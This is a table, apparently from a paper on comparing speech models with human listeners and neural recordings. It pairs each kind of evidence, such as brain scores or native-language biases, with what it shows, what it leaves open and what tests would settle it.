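| Order of difficulty across contrasts, or a native language effect | Training on a language produces biases like those of its speakers | Whether the biases come from categories or from a reshaped perceptual space | Preregistered predictions for new contrasts and a third group of listeners |
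| Effects of neighbouring sounds | The model uses context in the same direction as listeners | Whether it has learned a rule, a frequency or the physics of speaking | Sequences for which these explanations predict different answers, and changes to the model's activity during the neighbouring sound |
| Errors on distorted speech | Model and listeners depend on some of the same cues | Whether they process the cues in the same way | Distortions that help people but should not help the model, or the reverse |
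| Brain score above acoustic baselines | The layer contains information that also shapes the brain area's response | Which information it is, and whether it is specific to language | Controlled stimuli, more than one similarity measure, and the same test in animals |
| Versions of a model that differ in one factor | That factor changes the match | Which property of the stimuli accounts for the change | Several training runs per version, and stimuli that vary one property at a time |
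| Layers that follow the order of brain areas | Both build up from short stretches of sound to longer ones | Whether the steps in between are alike | Profiles of similarity across regions, predicted before the recordings |
| Brain-tuning | The recordings contain information that the model lacked | Whether text or phoneme labels would supply the same information | Tuning on text features as a control, and ABX tests before and after tuning |
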